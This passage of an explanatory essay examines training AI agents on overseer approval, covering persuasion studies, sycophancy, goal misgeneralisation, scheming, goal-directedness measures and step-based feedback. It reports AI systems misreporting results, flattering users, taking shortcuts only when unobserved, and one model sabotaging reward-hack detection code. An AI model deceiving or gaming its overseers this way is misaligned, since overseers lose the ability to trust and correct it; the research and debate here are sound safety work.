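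The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it persuaded people better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

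These results suggest that overseers could take the simple precaution of limiting how much an agent may write in support of a proposal. However, a short explanation may leave out what the overseer needs to know.

Persuasion also wears off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an agent that acts as soon as the overseer approves would act before the effect fades.

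A passing remark has much less influence than a whole conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect, while the single conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

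Four in ten people in the first group never saw an argument about basic income. That doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect on those who did was only 0.068 standard deviations. The group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it. But Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be restrained, and they changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade.

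An overseer's situation is closer to the single conversation, because every proposal she reads is about the action she has to rate, while most chatbot users rarely discuss any given policy. The eight-week result is more relevant to an agent that slips a slanted remark into unrelated work. Neither experiment trained a model on the ratings of the person it was trying to persuade, as approval training would.

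### Judging before or after the consequences

A customer who is misled about a booking may only find out at the airport, so one remedy for misleading answers is to let people rate them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a rating given straight after a conversation reflects what the user expects to happen, so a chatbot can improve its rating by raising false hopes. In their method, a separate model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and the rater sees this before giving a score. The simulation doesn't treat the chatbot's claims as facts, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

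In a test of this, 200 people shopped for products such as televisions with one of two chatbots. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a certain screen resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. True utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the maximum for the lowest price.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated results |
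|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers liked both chatbots equally well at first, so immediate ratings could not have shown which one was giving bad advice. The effect on general sycophancy was much smaller. On a standard test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and the new method lowered it to 0.667. A language model, rather than people, gave the ratings used in training.

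Farquhar and colleagues object to judging actions in hindsight because it can bring back the multi-step cheating that MONA prevents, as it did in their loan test. They prefer to have overseers judge actions in advance and to deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers better help.

Both sides can be right. Suppose the shop's owner rates three actions when the assistant proposes them and again a month later.

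| What the assistant does | Her rating beforehand | What she sees a month later | Her rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the address form | 0.8 | Complaints have halved | 0.9 |
| Claims to have made an even better repair, but changes nothing | 0.9 | Parcels still go astray | 0.1 |
| Files complaints as "questions" | 0.2 | Complaints have almost disappeared | 1.0 |

The overseer rewards the false claim if she judges beforehand, while judging afterwards lets her catch the lie but leads her to reward the misfiling. Hindsight helps when it shows her something the assistant can't influence and does harm when the assistant has shaped what she sees. In Liang and colleagues' shop, nothing the chatbot said could change a television's resolution. In the loan test, however, the decision that set the approval depended on the agent's own summary. An agent working for months on the owner's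 systems has many more opportunities to shape the evidence than a chatbot answering one question, so Farquhar and colleagues' warning matters more for long tasks.

Ratings given in hindsight can also reward bad advice if they come before the harm appears. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulated users who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks.

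### Do these failures count as graceful?

Christiano expected a careless overseer to end up with a lackadaisical agent, not a hostile one. Much everyday sycophancy fits this description. A model that lists too many reasons in favor of a user's plan is less useful than it should be, but the harm is usually probably small. None of the failures in this section resembles the break-ins of 2026.

Other failures went beyond dull answers. The GPT-4o update encouraged people to act on impulse, and Williams and colleagues' model encouraged simulated users to take drugs. A single answer like these can seriously harm a vulnerable person. Raters preferred the bad answers, so training could push the models toward them. It could not have done so if the raters had lazily given every answer the same score.

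Christiano also argued that an agent has no reason to hide a problem unless its overseer would approve of hiding it. The booking assistant hid one because users gave honest error messages a thumbs-down. They would surely have objected if they had known about the lie, so an agent that predicted their considered judgement would have told the truth. Wen and colleagues' results with models trained on true correctness also support this defence of his claim. The claim therefore holds up better for the considered judgement he had in mind than for the quick ratings developers collect, but developers need a way to obtain considered judgements before they can train on them.

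Whether anyone notices a failure matters as much as how bad it is. The GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users, but its fault was obvious enough that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A model that misleads only 2% of its users might go undetected for much longer, since the standard tests missed this behavior. An owner would eventually notice if an assistant's work was merely dull, but Wen and colleagues' raters approved more of the models' answers after training and had no reason to suspect a problem.

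## Whether training on approval can leave an agent with goals of its own

An overseer can't choose what her agent learns from her approval, even if she never approves of a wrong action. Training changes the agent until its actions earn high ratings, and different motives can lead to the same actions.

In the best-known demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct throughout training, and the agent could still jump over obstacles, but it was heading for the wrong thing. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

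*Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes another case, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept collecting penalties.

### Different motives, same ratings

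Suppose the shop's owner rates every action correctly, and three assistants have all learned to correct the address form. They differ only in what they are trying to achieve.

| What the assistant pursues | While the owner is checking | When nobody will check |
|---|---|---|
| Actions she would endorse on reflection | Corrects the form | Corrects the form |
| High numbers in the ratings spreadsheet | Corrects the form | Edits the spreadsheet |
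| Fewer complaints | Corrects the form | Hides the complaints link |

These assistants all get the same ratings from her during training, so which one she ends up with depends on what was easiest for the network to learn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that safety researchers have focused too much on AI systems whose goal is a high reward in the current episode, and have neglected related motives that are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

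The variety of the training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare behaviours that happen to earn reward with reasoning about how to earn it. In the model, more varied training makes the reasoning more likely to win out, presumably because a habit such as correcting forms earns reward in one kind of task, while thinking about the reward helps in all of them. With enough variety, such reasoning can take over even if it is very rare at the start. A toy model can't forecast how real systems will behave, but developers do train general-purpose agents on very varied tasks.

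### Predicting far-sighted ratings

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent trained myopically may still think about later results, even though it never receives credit for them. The owner rates the address form 0.9 because she expects fewer complaints in weeks two and three. The assistant has to work out what will happen in those weeks to predict such a rating in an unfamiliar case. If the ratings equal the action values, training on this far-sighted approval favours the same planning as training on the later rewards, though the planning helps because it improves the agent's guesses about the ratings rather than because it leads to the rewards.

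Ngo complained that proposals for short-sighted agents tend to describe a short-sighted training process without explaining why it would produce a short-sighted agent. He also suspected that ordinary training could develop "approval-directed" thinking just as well, whatever that thinking turns out to be.

Shah agreed about the thinking, and said his own case for approval was about what training rewards, not what the agent comes to want. He also conceded that if an agent is to become more capable than its overseer, designers have to hope it extends her ratings sensibly to cases she couldn't have judged. He didn't expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training at producing an agent that does this.

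Evan Hubinger, another researcher in the discussion, cared more about short-sighted thinking than about short-sighted training. He saw short-sighted thinking as a defence against a model that behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal. He favoured training a model to imitate an overseer instead of seeking her approval. Ngo asked what would make such a model think "I'll do what she would do now" instead of pursuing whatever she is pursuing. Hubinger had pointed out that a model that imitates her behaves differently from one that shares her goals, since an imitator also copies her quirks. But that only helps if the training data contain enough quirks to reveal the difference.

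Ngo applied the same reasoning to tampering. He thought that, with basic precautions, an agent would never stumble on a way to rewrite its own training code, so an agent that found one must have been looking for it. He concluded that designers should worry about where that intention comes from, and he didn't expect a discount rate of zero to prevent it. His premise now looks weak for coding agents, which can find the file containing their tests by listing a directory, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that premise.

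### Approval for the agent's own thoughts

Christiano had already raised the problem in his 2014 post on Arbital. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might do this in a goal-directed way, running whatever calculation he expects to improve the prediction, which would give him a goal "on the inside". Christiano's solution was to make the internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. If Hugh's judgements are coherent, a series of steps he approves of should produce behaviour he approves of.

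Suppose Hugh would wrongly give an action a high rating because he doesn't understand it. An agent that seeks the highest rating has a reason to look for such actions. If Hugh's approval also guides how the agent searches, it has to consider at each step whether he would like it to look there, and he wouldn't approve of a search for actions he would misjudge. Christiano describes this as the difference between winning approval and winning "approval for approved reasons".

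One objection is that checking for approval leads to an infinite regress, because deciding whether Hugh would approve of moving a number within the computer's memory itself requires moving numbers. Christiano replied that goal-directed programs are in the same position. They carry out their lowest-level instructions because a programmer wrote them, without checking that each one serves the goal. An approval-directed agent can likewise follow simple rules that somebody chose because they tend to lead to approved actions.

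It is less clear whether anyone can build such components. Christiano noted that there is far more data about cause and effect than about what a particular user approves of. But he thought approval was sometimes easier to program. He had recently written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. He could also have used that model to determine when the program should request more labels.

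None of this applies if engineers search over whole agents and keep the ones that score well. Christiano wrote that such a search gives only "very crude control" over how the resulting intelligence is used. The winning agent's internals would probably be optimised for whatever test of approval-directedness the engineers applied, which would make the agent goal-directed, with the test as its goal. Christiano said that whether approval-directed agents can avoid internal goals was probably the most important question for follow-up work, and he guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. He later became more hopeful about training approval-directed agents through this kind of search.

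Developers train large networks mostly on their outward behavior, but the networks now write out much of their reasoning. Ngo's definition of myopic training counts an agent's thoughts as part of its action, so an overseer can rate them too. He thought this could help somewhat to catch manipulative plans, such as ones that change a lot as soon as somebody pays attention, but he doubted that rating thoughts could teach an agent to be competent.

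### Looking for the evaluator's mistakes

Alex Turner sided with Shah against Ngo in 2020 but later came to think that an agent built to maximise an evaluator's output has the wrong kind of motive. Ryan Carey had warned that a strong optimiser will run into actions whose predicted ratings are far too high, and Turner worried that it will seek them out.

Turner compared two agents meant to make diamonds. One prefers plans that it expects to lead to more diamonds. The other prefers plans that a diamond-evaluating program would score highly. Both may contain the same evaluator, but training has rewarded the second agent for high scores, so it has learned a good deal about the evaluator and readily comes up with plans such as studying the evaluator's code. The first might happen on a plan that fools its evaluator, but nothing in its past has taught it to search for one. Turner thinks approval-directed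 agents are of the second kind, with an idealised version of human approval as the evaluator.

Shah wasn't persuaded by the distinction. Turner's sketch of a program for the agent that wants diamonds also picked plans by the output of a predictive model. In both agents, some component has to notice when a plan would trick it. An evaluator that considers plans at length could give low scores to those that would get it fooled or replaced. Shah said he had no coherent definition of evaluator-maximisers that included approval-directed agents but excluded Turner's program.

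He also asked how training would produce an agent with the right values in the first place. His example was a child whose upbringing is supposed to make him value hard work. The child learns to value challenges instead, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Turner tried to summarise their disagreement by guessing how each of them would rate the difficulties:

| Task | Turner | Shah |
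|---|---|---|
| Make an agent care about an evaluator's output | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Make an agent care about the thing itself | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Hard | Hard |

In theory, Christiano's internal approval partly answers Turner, because an agent that needs approval for each line of thought can't freely study its evaluator. But Turner's point is about what training actually instills in an agent, and training on ratings rewards knowledge of the rater. The model that learned to spot the 2% of simulated users who liked harmful encouragement had acquired such knowledge.

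### Rules, and rules when someone is looking

Steven Byrnes makes a broader case against most training signals in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. An overseer's ratings are behaviorist unless she can also see what the agent is thinking. *Scheming* means pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to do something very harmful.

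He argues that, to the agent, being punished for lying looks the same as being punished for getting caught. Suppose the shop's owner rates honest work 1, a shortcut she catches −10, and a shortcut she misses 3, and that she catches nine shortcuts in ten. An assistant that takes every shortcut averages 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 3 = −8.7. One that never takes any averages 1. One that takes only the shortcuts she will miss averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. If she catches 99 in 100, the last average falls to 1.02, which is still above 1, so better checking reduces the gain from sneaking but doesn't turn it into a loss.

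Byrnes expects the agent to generalise from such small successes to much larger ambitions. He doesn't think traps would prevent this. A prisoner who is caught and harshly punished several times learns which escapes fail, but he will still escape if a riot leaves the gates open. Byrnes also doesn't expect the agent to learn "never break the rules" just because that rule is simpler, since game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

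Shah objected to the demand for perfect oversight. He thought overseers with AI assistants need only be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. In the example, if the assistant can't tell which shortcuts the owner will miss, it does best by taking none. Shah accused Byrnes of treating the hostile AI as flawless and the helpful ones as deeply flawed. Byrnes answered that he was making a claim about what the agent would like to do, even if it never got the chance. Similarly, a small child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to outer space, and adults can't stop him from wanting this even though they can easily stop him from going.

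Shah and Byrnes also disagreed about how far ahead a trained agent would plan. Shah argued that training encourages a bid for power only if the bid pays off within the period the reward covers, which is currently short. MONA shortens that period to one step. Byrnes replied that people plan well beyond anything they have received rewards for, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. He rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make agents less capable, and secondarily because he fears that short-term training might accidentally produce long-term desires. Shah shares that fear to some extent, but said it supports "this might happen", not "this is doomed". Byrnes then played the point down in his post.

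Byrnes was writing mainly about future systems that learn the way he thinks brains do. He grants that training chatbots on human ratings hasn't produced anything of the sort. He thinks this is because that training is weak, since most of a chatbot's ability comes from imitating text, and because it resembles MONA. He expects both protections to fade as developers rely more on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. A reader added that as AI systems take on longer jobs, each reward may come to cover a year or more of work.

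### Pride when nobody is watching

People grow up among others who praise and blame what they can see, yet most don't become schemers. Byrnes tries to explain this in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025) by proposing that the human brain has a built-in *Approval Reward*. When someone I care about is paying attention to me and seems pleased, I feel good, and the same circuit responds more faintly when I imagine her reaction. I can therefore feel proud of keeping a rule that nobody will ever know I kept.

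According to Byrnes, if a designer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to want someone to notice it following the rules. The result is different in humans because their reward responds to thoughts as well as actions, so it isn't behaviorist.

Human long-term planning, as Byrnes describes it, looks a lot like MONA. Byrnes thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car enjoys saving from the first day, because she is proud of the plan and tells her friends about it. Likewise, no discount rate explains why an 18-year-old takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years, since he has never received the reward for being one. In both cases, immediate approval of a step motivates the person, rather than the step's distant result.

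Approval Reward also makes people shift blame, claim credit, sugar-coat bad news and flatter one another. Byrnes thinks it stops working when we deal with people we regard as enemies or as unimportant, and that we can avoid the bad feeling it causes by not thinking about someone who would disapprove. His theory of the circuit behind it is speculative, and he says scientists have not yet identified the neurons involved.

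Whether AI systems will have anything similar depends on how people build them. Language models imitate human writing, so they show some of the same behaviour, but researchers disagree about whether it will last. Agents that learn purely from reinforcement will have it only if programmers put it into the reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do that yet. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that someone has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and asks him what reward function to write, a question he is still trying to answer.

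### What a model learns from learning to cheat

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) gives more direct evidence that training can teach a model behavior its designers never rewarded. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments where those tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests, cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about how to appear aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

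Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but the model still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if ratings mostly shape behavior in situations like those the raters see.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It cheated as much as before, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. The actions and rewards were much the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the model interpreted its own cheating. This makes it hard to infer an agent's motives from its reward alone. Training on approval could avoid teaching an agent that it gets ahead by breaking rules, provided the overseer judges its actions by the intent behind them. This remains a guess, however, because the experiment didn't use an approval-trained agent.

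### Trying to measure goals

If training signals don't settle what an agent pursues, perhaps its behaviour does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score an agent by how much better one can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, compared with guessing at random. Suppose a mouse at a fork goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is

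0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends on how consistently the mouse responds to the cheese, whether it approaches or avoids it.

An investigator could test how well each of two goals, few complaints and high ratings, predicts what the shop's assistant does. If actions that lead to fewer complaints always get higher ratings from the owner, both goals predict the same choices, and observing those choices can't show which goal explains them better. The investigator needs cases where the goals conflict, such as the hidden link, but an assistant that recognises the test may change its behaviour.

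A low score may also mean that the agent is incompetent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* corrects for this by first testing the skills a task requires and then calculating

(actual result − random result) / (best result those skills allow − random result)

A model scores 0.5 if it builds a tower of blocks 16.5 cm high when random choices would give 15 cm and full use of its skills would give 18 cm. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. Typically, they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the job. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. All eight models are now old. The measure also covers only the goal given in the prompt, so it can't detect a goal that nobody suspects.

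Other researchers examine the network's internal workings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on navigating small grids one move at a time. When the grid included a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves went towards it. On grids with two equally short routes, the model reached the exit 71.4% of the time when a useless key lay on one of them, compared with 75.5% without the key.

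The team then trained small networks to read the model's internal activity, and with them recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. The longer plans were clearest before the model wrote out its reasoning, and afterwards the activity was mostly about the next move. This fits Ngo's argument, since a system that produces one move at a time can still represent several ahead. But the researchers didn't train the model themselves, so the result doesn't show what one-step approval would have done to those plans.

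Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether its training feedback had been sparse or dense. They reason that an agent with few rewards to aim for must look further ahead. The classifier also worked on models trained with a different set of mathematics problems. In the language-model test, though, "sparse" meant feedback on one random fragment of each text instead of every fragment, which doesn't obviously require more foresight.

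Rajcic and Søgaard object that neither approach can distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. For an approval-trained agent, the important distinction is between pleasing the overseer and pleasing her only while she is looking. The two authors also note that these models assume a single agent in an otherwise passive world. If two mice want the same cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and working out the best strategies quickly becomes unmanageable. Much the same problem arises when an overseer changes her ratings in response to the agent and the agent anticipates those changes.

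Their criticism counts more against treating a score as a fact about the agent's mind than against using it as a warning. If "high ratings in the spreadsheet" predicts an assistant's behaviour better than "what the owner would endorse" does, the owner has good reason to take away its access to the spreadsheet, whether or not high ratings are truly its goal.

### Whether a model should have values of its own

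Developers have to decide which motive to aim for, even if they can't be sure of getting it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude discusses a model that cares only about conforming to an outside source, such as a company or a document. Such a model would refuse to help with a biological weapon because the source forbids it, without caring about the victims. Anthropic acknowledges that this model seems less likely to resist human control for the sake of its own values. But it worries that the model would have no other ethics to fall back on if it stopped conforming, and that training for obedience and indifference might have bad effects elsewhere. Anthropic therefore tries to give Claude values of its own while asking it to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight.

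By contrast, OpenAI's *Model Spec*, as revised in 2025, states that the model should pursue only goals that follow from the document and from the instructions of people entitled to give them. The model should not adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, accumulating resources or enforcing morality. OpenAI lists misaligned goals among the risks it wants the document to reduce.

Both documents also tell the model not to flatter its users, so neither company wants an agent that chases high ratings. Anthropic's worry about conformity applies to Christiano's design as well, because an agent that loses its picture of the overseer has nothing else to guide it. Christiano would answer that even a rough picture of a person rules out killing her. Anthropic's approach has its own risk, which is that a slightly wrong set of values could lead a capable model to resist correction. The constitution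 ranks oversight so high for this reason.

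## How much an approval-directed agent can achieve

An approval-directed agent will pass over an excellent plan if its overseer doesn't see the point of it. Christiano acknowledged this in his 2014 post on Arbital, which calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits how good the decisions can be. An approval-directed chess program, for example, makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves are better.

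One of Christiano's three main concerns was whether approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, but he was "cautiously optimistic". He later set a demanding standard for success. If people can automate a task by any method, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it without using many more resources. For example, if an AI system could design a rocket when that was the best way to get more paperclips, an approval-directed version should be able to design one for people without side effects they would object to. He admitted that some tasks look hard for this approach. For example, training a drone on how well it flies is much easier than having it explain to a person why a particular motor command was right.

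### Judging is easier than devising

How much an approval-directed agent can achieve depends on what its overseer can recognise as good, and people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have produced. Mathematicians failed for over 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. As Anthropic recounts in an article on the theorem, Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive check, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a gap, which Wiles took a year to close. Judging the proof was far quicker than devising it, but it still took several experts, and a quick reading would probably have missed the gap.

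Suppose the shop's owner and her assistant each come up with a good plan only one time in five. The assistant draws up 100 plans, and she approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. She therefore approves 18 good plans and 8 bad ones, so 69% of the approved plans are good, compared with 20% of the plans either would make alone. If she approved 40% of the bad plans, the figure would fall from 69% to 36%. It would fall further if the assistant learned which bad plans she tends to like.

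David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Filan that he finds it much easier to evaluate research proposals than to come up with them. He often tells a student that an idea is great even though he would never have thought of it. He therefore expects that an agent trained on his feedback could become a much better researcher than he is, and that feedback from better researchers would take it further. He doesn't claim that it would match an agent trained on outcomes with a well-specified reward, but he hopes it would be good enough for work such as automating alignment research.

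An approval-directed agent can also achieve more if its overseer, Hugh, judges small steps. Christiano noted that an agent built from many approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, even though Hugh would approve of each part's work, which Christiano called "a feature, not a bug". This does extend what the agent can do, but Hugh can no longer check the whole, so he could miss a mistake that only shows up when the steps are combined.

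### Move 37

AlphaGo's Move 37, from its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the standard example of what an approval-directed agent might fail to achieve. Farquhar and colleagues write that the move looked like a blunder at first and that no human overseer could have predicted how good it was. They think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get such a move with MONA, but they add that Go is a special case because its reward is perfectly specified. Any strategy that wins at Go is a good one, however baffling it looks. When a task's reward is flawed, people can't always tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is brilliant or is exploiting the flaw.

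Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was a good example. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it. When he came back, he thought hard about his reply rather than treating the move as a mistake. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it once they saw it. Filan guessed that a top professional might have rated the move highly, but that a 5-dan amateur, a good player far below professional level, would not have.

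He thought AI-discovered openings were better examples. Some begin with a move that looks bad to a person because it seems to have an easy answer. The program then responds to that answer with something the person hadn't considered, and after two or three such replies, the first move no longer looks bad. An overseer could often see this by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200.

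Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate a move before rating it. Filan replied that people who studied Move 37 didn't think it was a blunder but weren't sure it was the best move. An approval-directed agent plays the move with the highest rating, so if the experts rate Move 37 as acceptable and a conventional move as slightly better, the agent plays the conventional one.

Filan proposed an experiment to replace some of this guesswork. Researchers would train a program like AlphaGo with MONA, using approval from another Go program that judges positions about as well as a 5-dan amateur. They would then measure how much stronger the new program became than the amateur. If training worked perfectly and looked only one move ahead, the program would always play the move the amateur would rate highest. Its advantage would then show how much better the amateur is at judging positions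 than at choosing moves. In a variant, the approving program could look a few moves ahead before rating a move. Lindner liked the idea and pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist. He expected the program to miss some exceptional moves but thought it might still become significantly superhuman if the approval was good enough.

### Looking a few steps ahead

An agent can make up for some of its overseer's mistakes by planning several steps itself and relying on her judgement only to evaluate the state they lead to. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, worked out how much this helps. In their model, an evaluator estimates the value of each state and is wrong by at most ε. The agent chooses the k-step plan with the highest sum of the real rewards along the way and the evaluator's estimate for the final state.

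Suppose the agent carries out each plan in full and then makes another. The final state lies k steps away, so its estimated value counts only γᵏ times as much as an immediate reward. The evaluator may overrate the end of the chosen plan by ε and underrate the end of the best plan by ε, which costs the agent at most 2γᵏε. The next plan starts k steps later, so its loss counts γᵏ times as much, and so on. The total loss is at most

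2γᵏε × (1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + …) = 2γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ)

With γ at 0.9 and k at 1, the bound is 2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 18 times ε. With k at 10, γᵏ is about 0.349, and the bound falls to 2 × 0.349 / 0.651 ≈ 1.07 times ε. If γ is higher, the distant future matters more, and the agent has to look further ahead for the same benefit.

| Steps the agent plans (k) | Largest loss when γ = 0.9 | Largest loss when γ = 0.99 |
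|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18ε | 198ε |
| 10 | 1.07ε | 18.9ε |
| 100 | under 0.0001ε | 1.15ε |

An example by Sun and colleagues shows that the loss can be this large. At each step, an agent chooses whether its next state will be good or bad, and it loses 1 point for every step it takes in the bad state. It can leave after one such step, so the bad state is worth exactly 1 point less than the good one. But the evaluator rates the bad state very slightly higher, with an error of just over ½ point for each state. With γ at 0.9, an agent that plans one step ahead enters the bad state and stays there, losing 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points, or 18 × ½. An agent that plans ten steps avoids the bad state until the end of each plan, where only the evaluator's estimate counts. It loses 1 point every ten steps, or about 0.54 points in total after discounting, which again matches the bound. An agent that made a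 new plan after every step would keep postponing the mistake and lose nothing here, although its general guarantee is weaker, at 2γᵏε / (1 − γ).

These bounds describe the worst case, so a longer plan may not help on every task. Sun and colleagues also tested the method on simulated control problems, with an evaluator trained on an expert's demonstrations. On the harder problems, such as making a one-legged robot hop, agents that looked one step ahead learned very little, and good performance required planning over about 20–30% of the original horizon. When agents had 200 steps to swing up a two-jointed arm, those that planned 50 or 100 steps ahead did significantly better than ordinary reinforcement learning without the evaluator.

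This is discouraging for one-step approval from a mediocre overseer. But the rewards in these simulations were correct, so planning further ahead carried no risk of reward hacking. In MONA's camera experiment, the hack eventually returned as the horizon got longer.

### Rewarding steps or results

Math problems are well suited to comparing feedback on steps with feedback on results, because the final answer is easy to check and people can judge the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* makes this comparison on grade-school problems. It reports how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step.

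One of their methods closely resembled MONA, treating each step as a separate episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and a network, trained on human judgements of steps, picked the best one for the model to continue from. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting solutions.

| How the model learned | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
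| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then choosing whole solutions with a network trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then choosing single steps with a network trained on human judgements | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In all four rows, a network trained on either final answers or steps also picked the model's answer from 96 attempts at test time. Choosing one step at a time therefore barely reduced accuracy, but it didn't beat the method in the third row either, partly because the network trained on final answers had learned to recognise bad steps. That network's predictions agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the labels it had learned from.

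The rates of faulty steps are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if a step counted as faulty only when both raters objected, and 22.8% if one objection was enough. The raters could also see a reference solution, which most overseers don't have.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a larger advantage for feedback on steps. They collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems and trained a version of GPT-4 to predict them. On the main test, this network picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when choosing among many solutions to each. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a network trained on final answers. Its lead on the main test grew with the number of solutions to choose from, so it seems to have been less likely than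 the other network to give high ratings to wrong solutions found by searching.

The two networks had learned from different data, but the advantage remained when Lightman and colleagues trained smaller networks on identical solutions. However, they studied only the networks that judge solutions and did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

Developers of reasoning models then took the opposite approach. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every step in a correct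 answer gets the same credit, even a useless one. Despite this crude feedback, the model's score on a competition for strong high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to check its work and try other approaches without anyone teaching it to.

DeepSeek avoided learned judges of reasoning, whether they judged steps or results, because models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining them also takes a lot of computing power and complicates training. The company also skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. This limit is another form of Christiano's ceiling.

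R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier for people to follow but slightly lowered performance.

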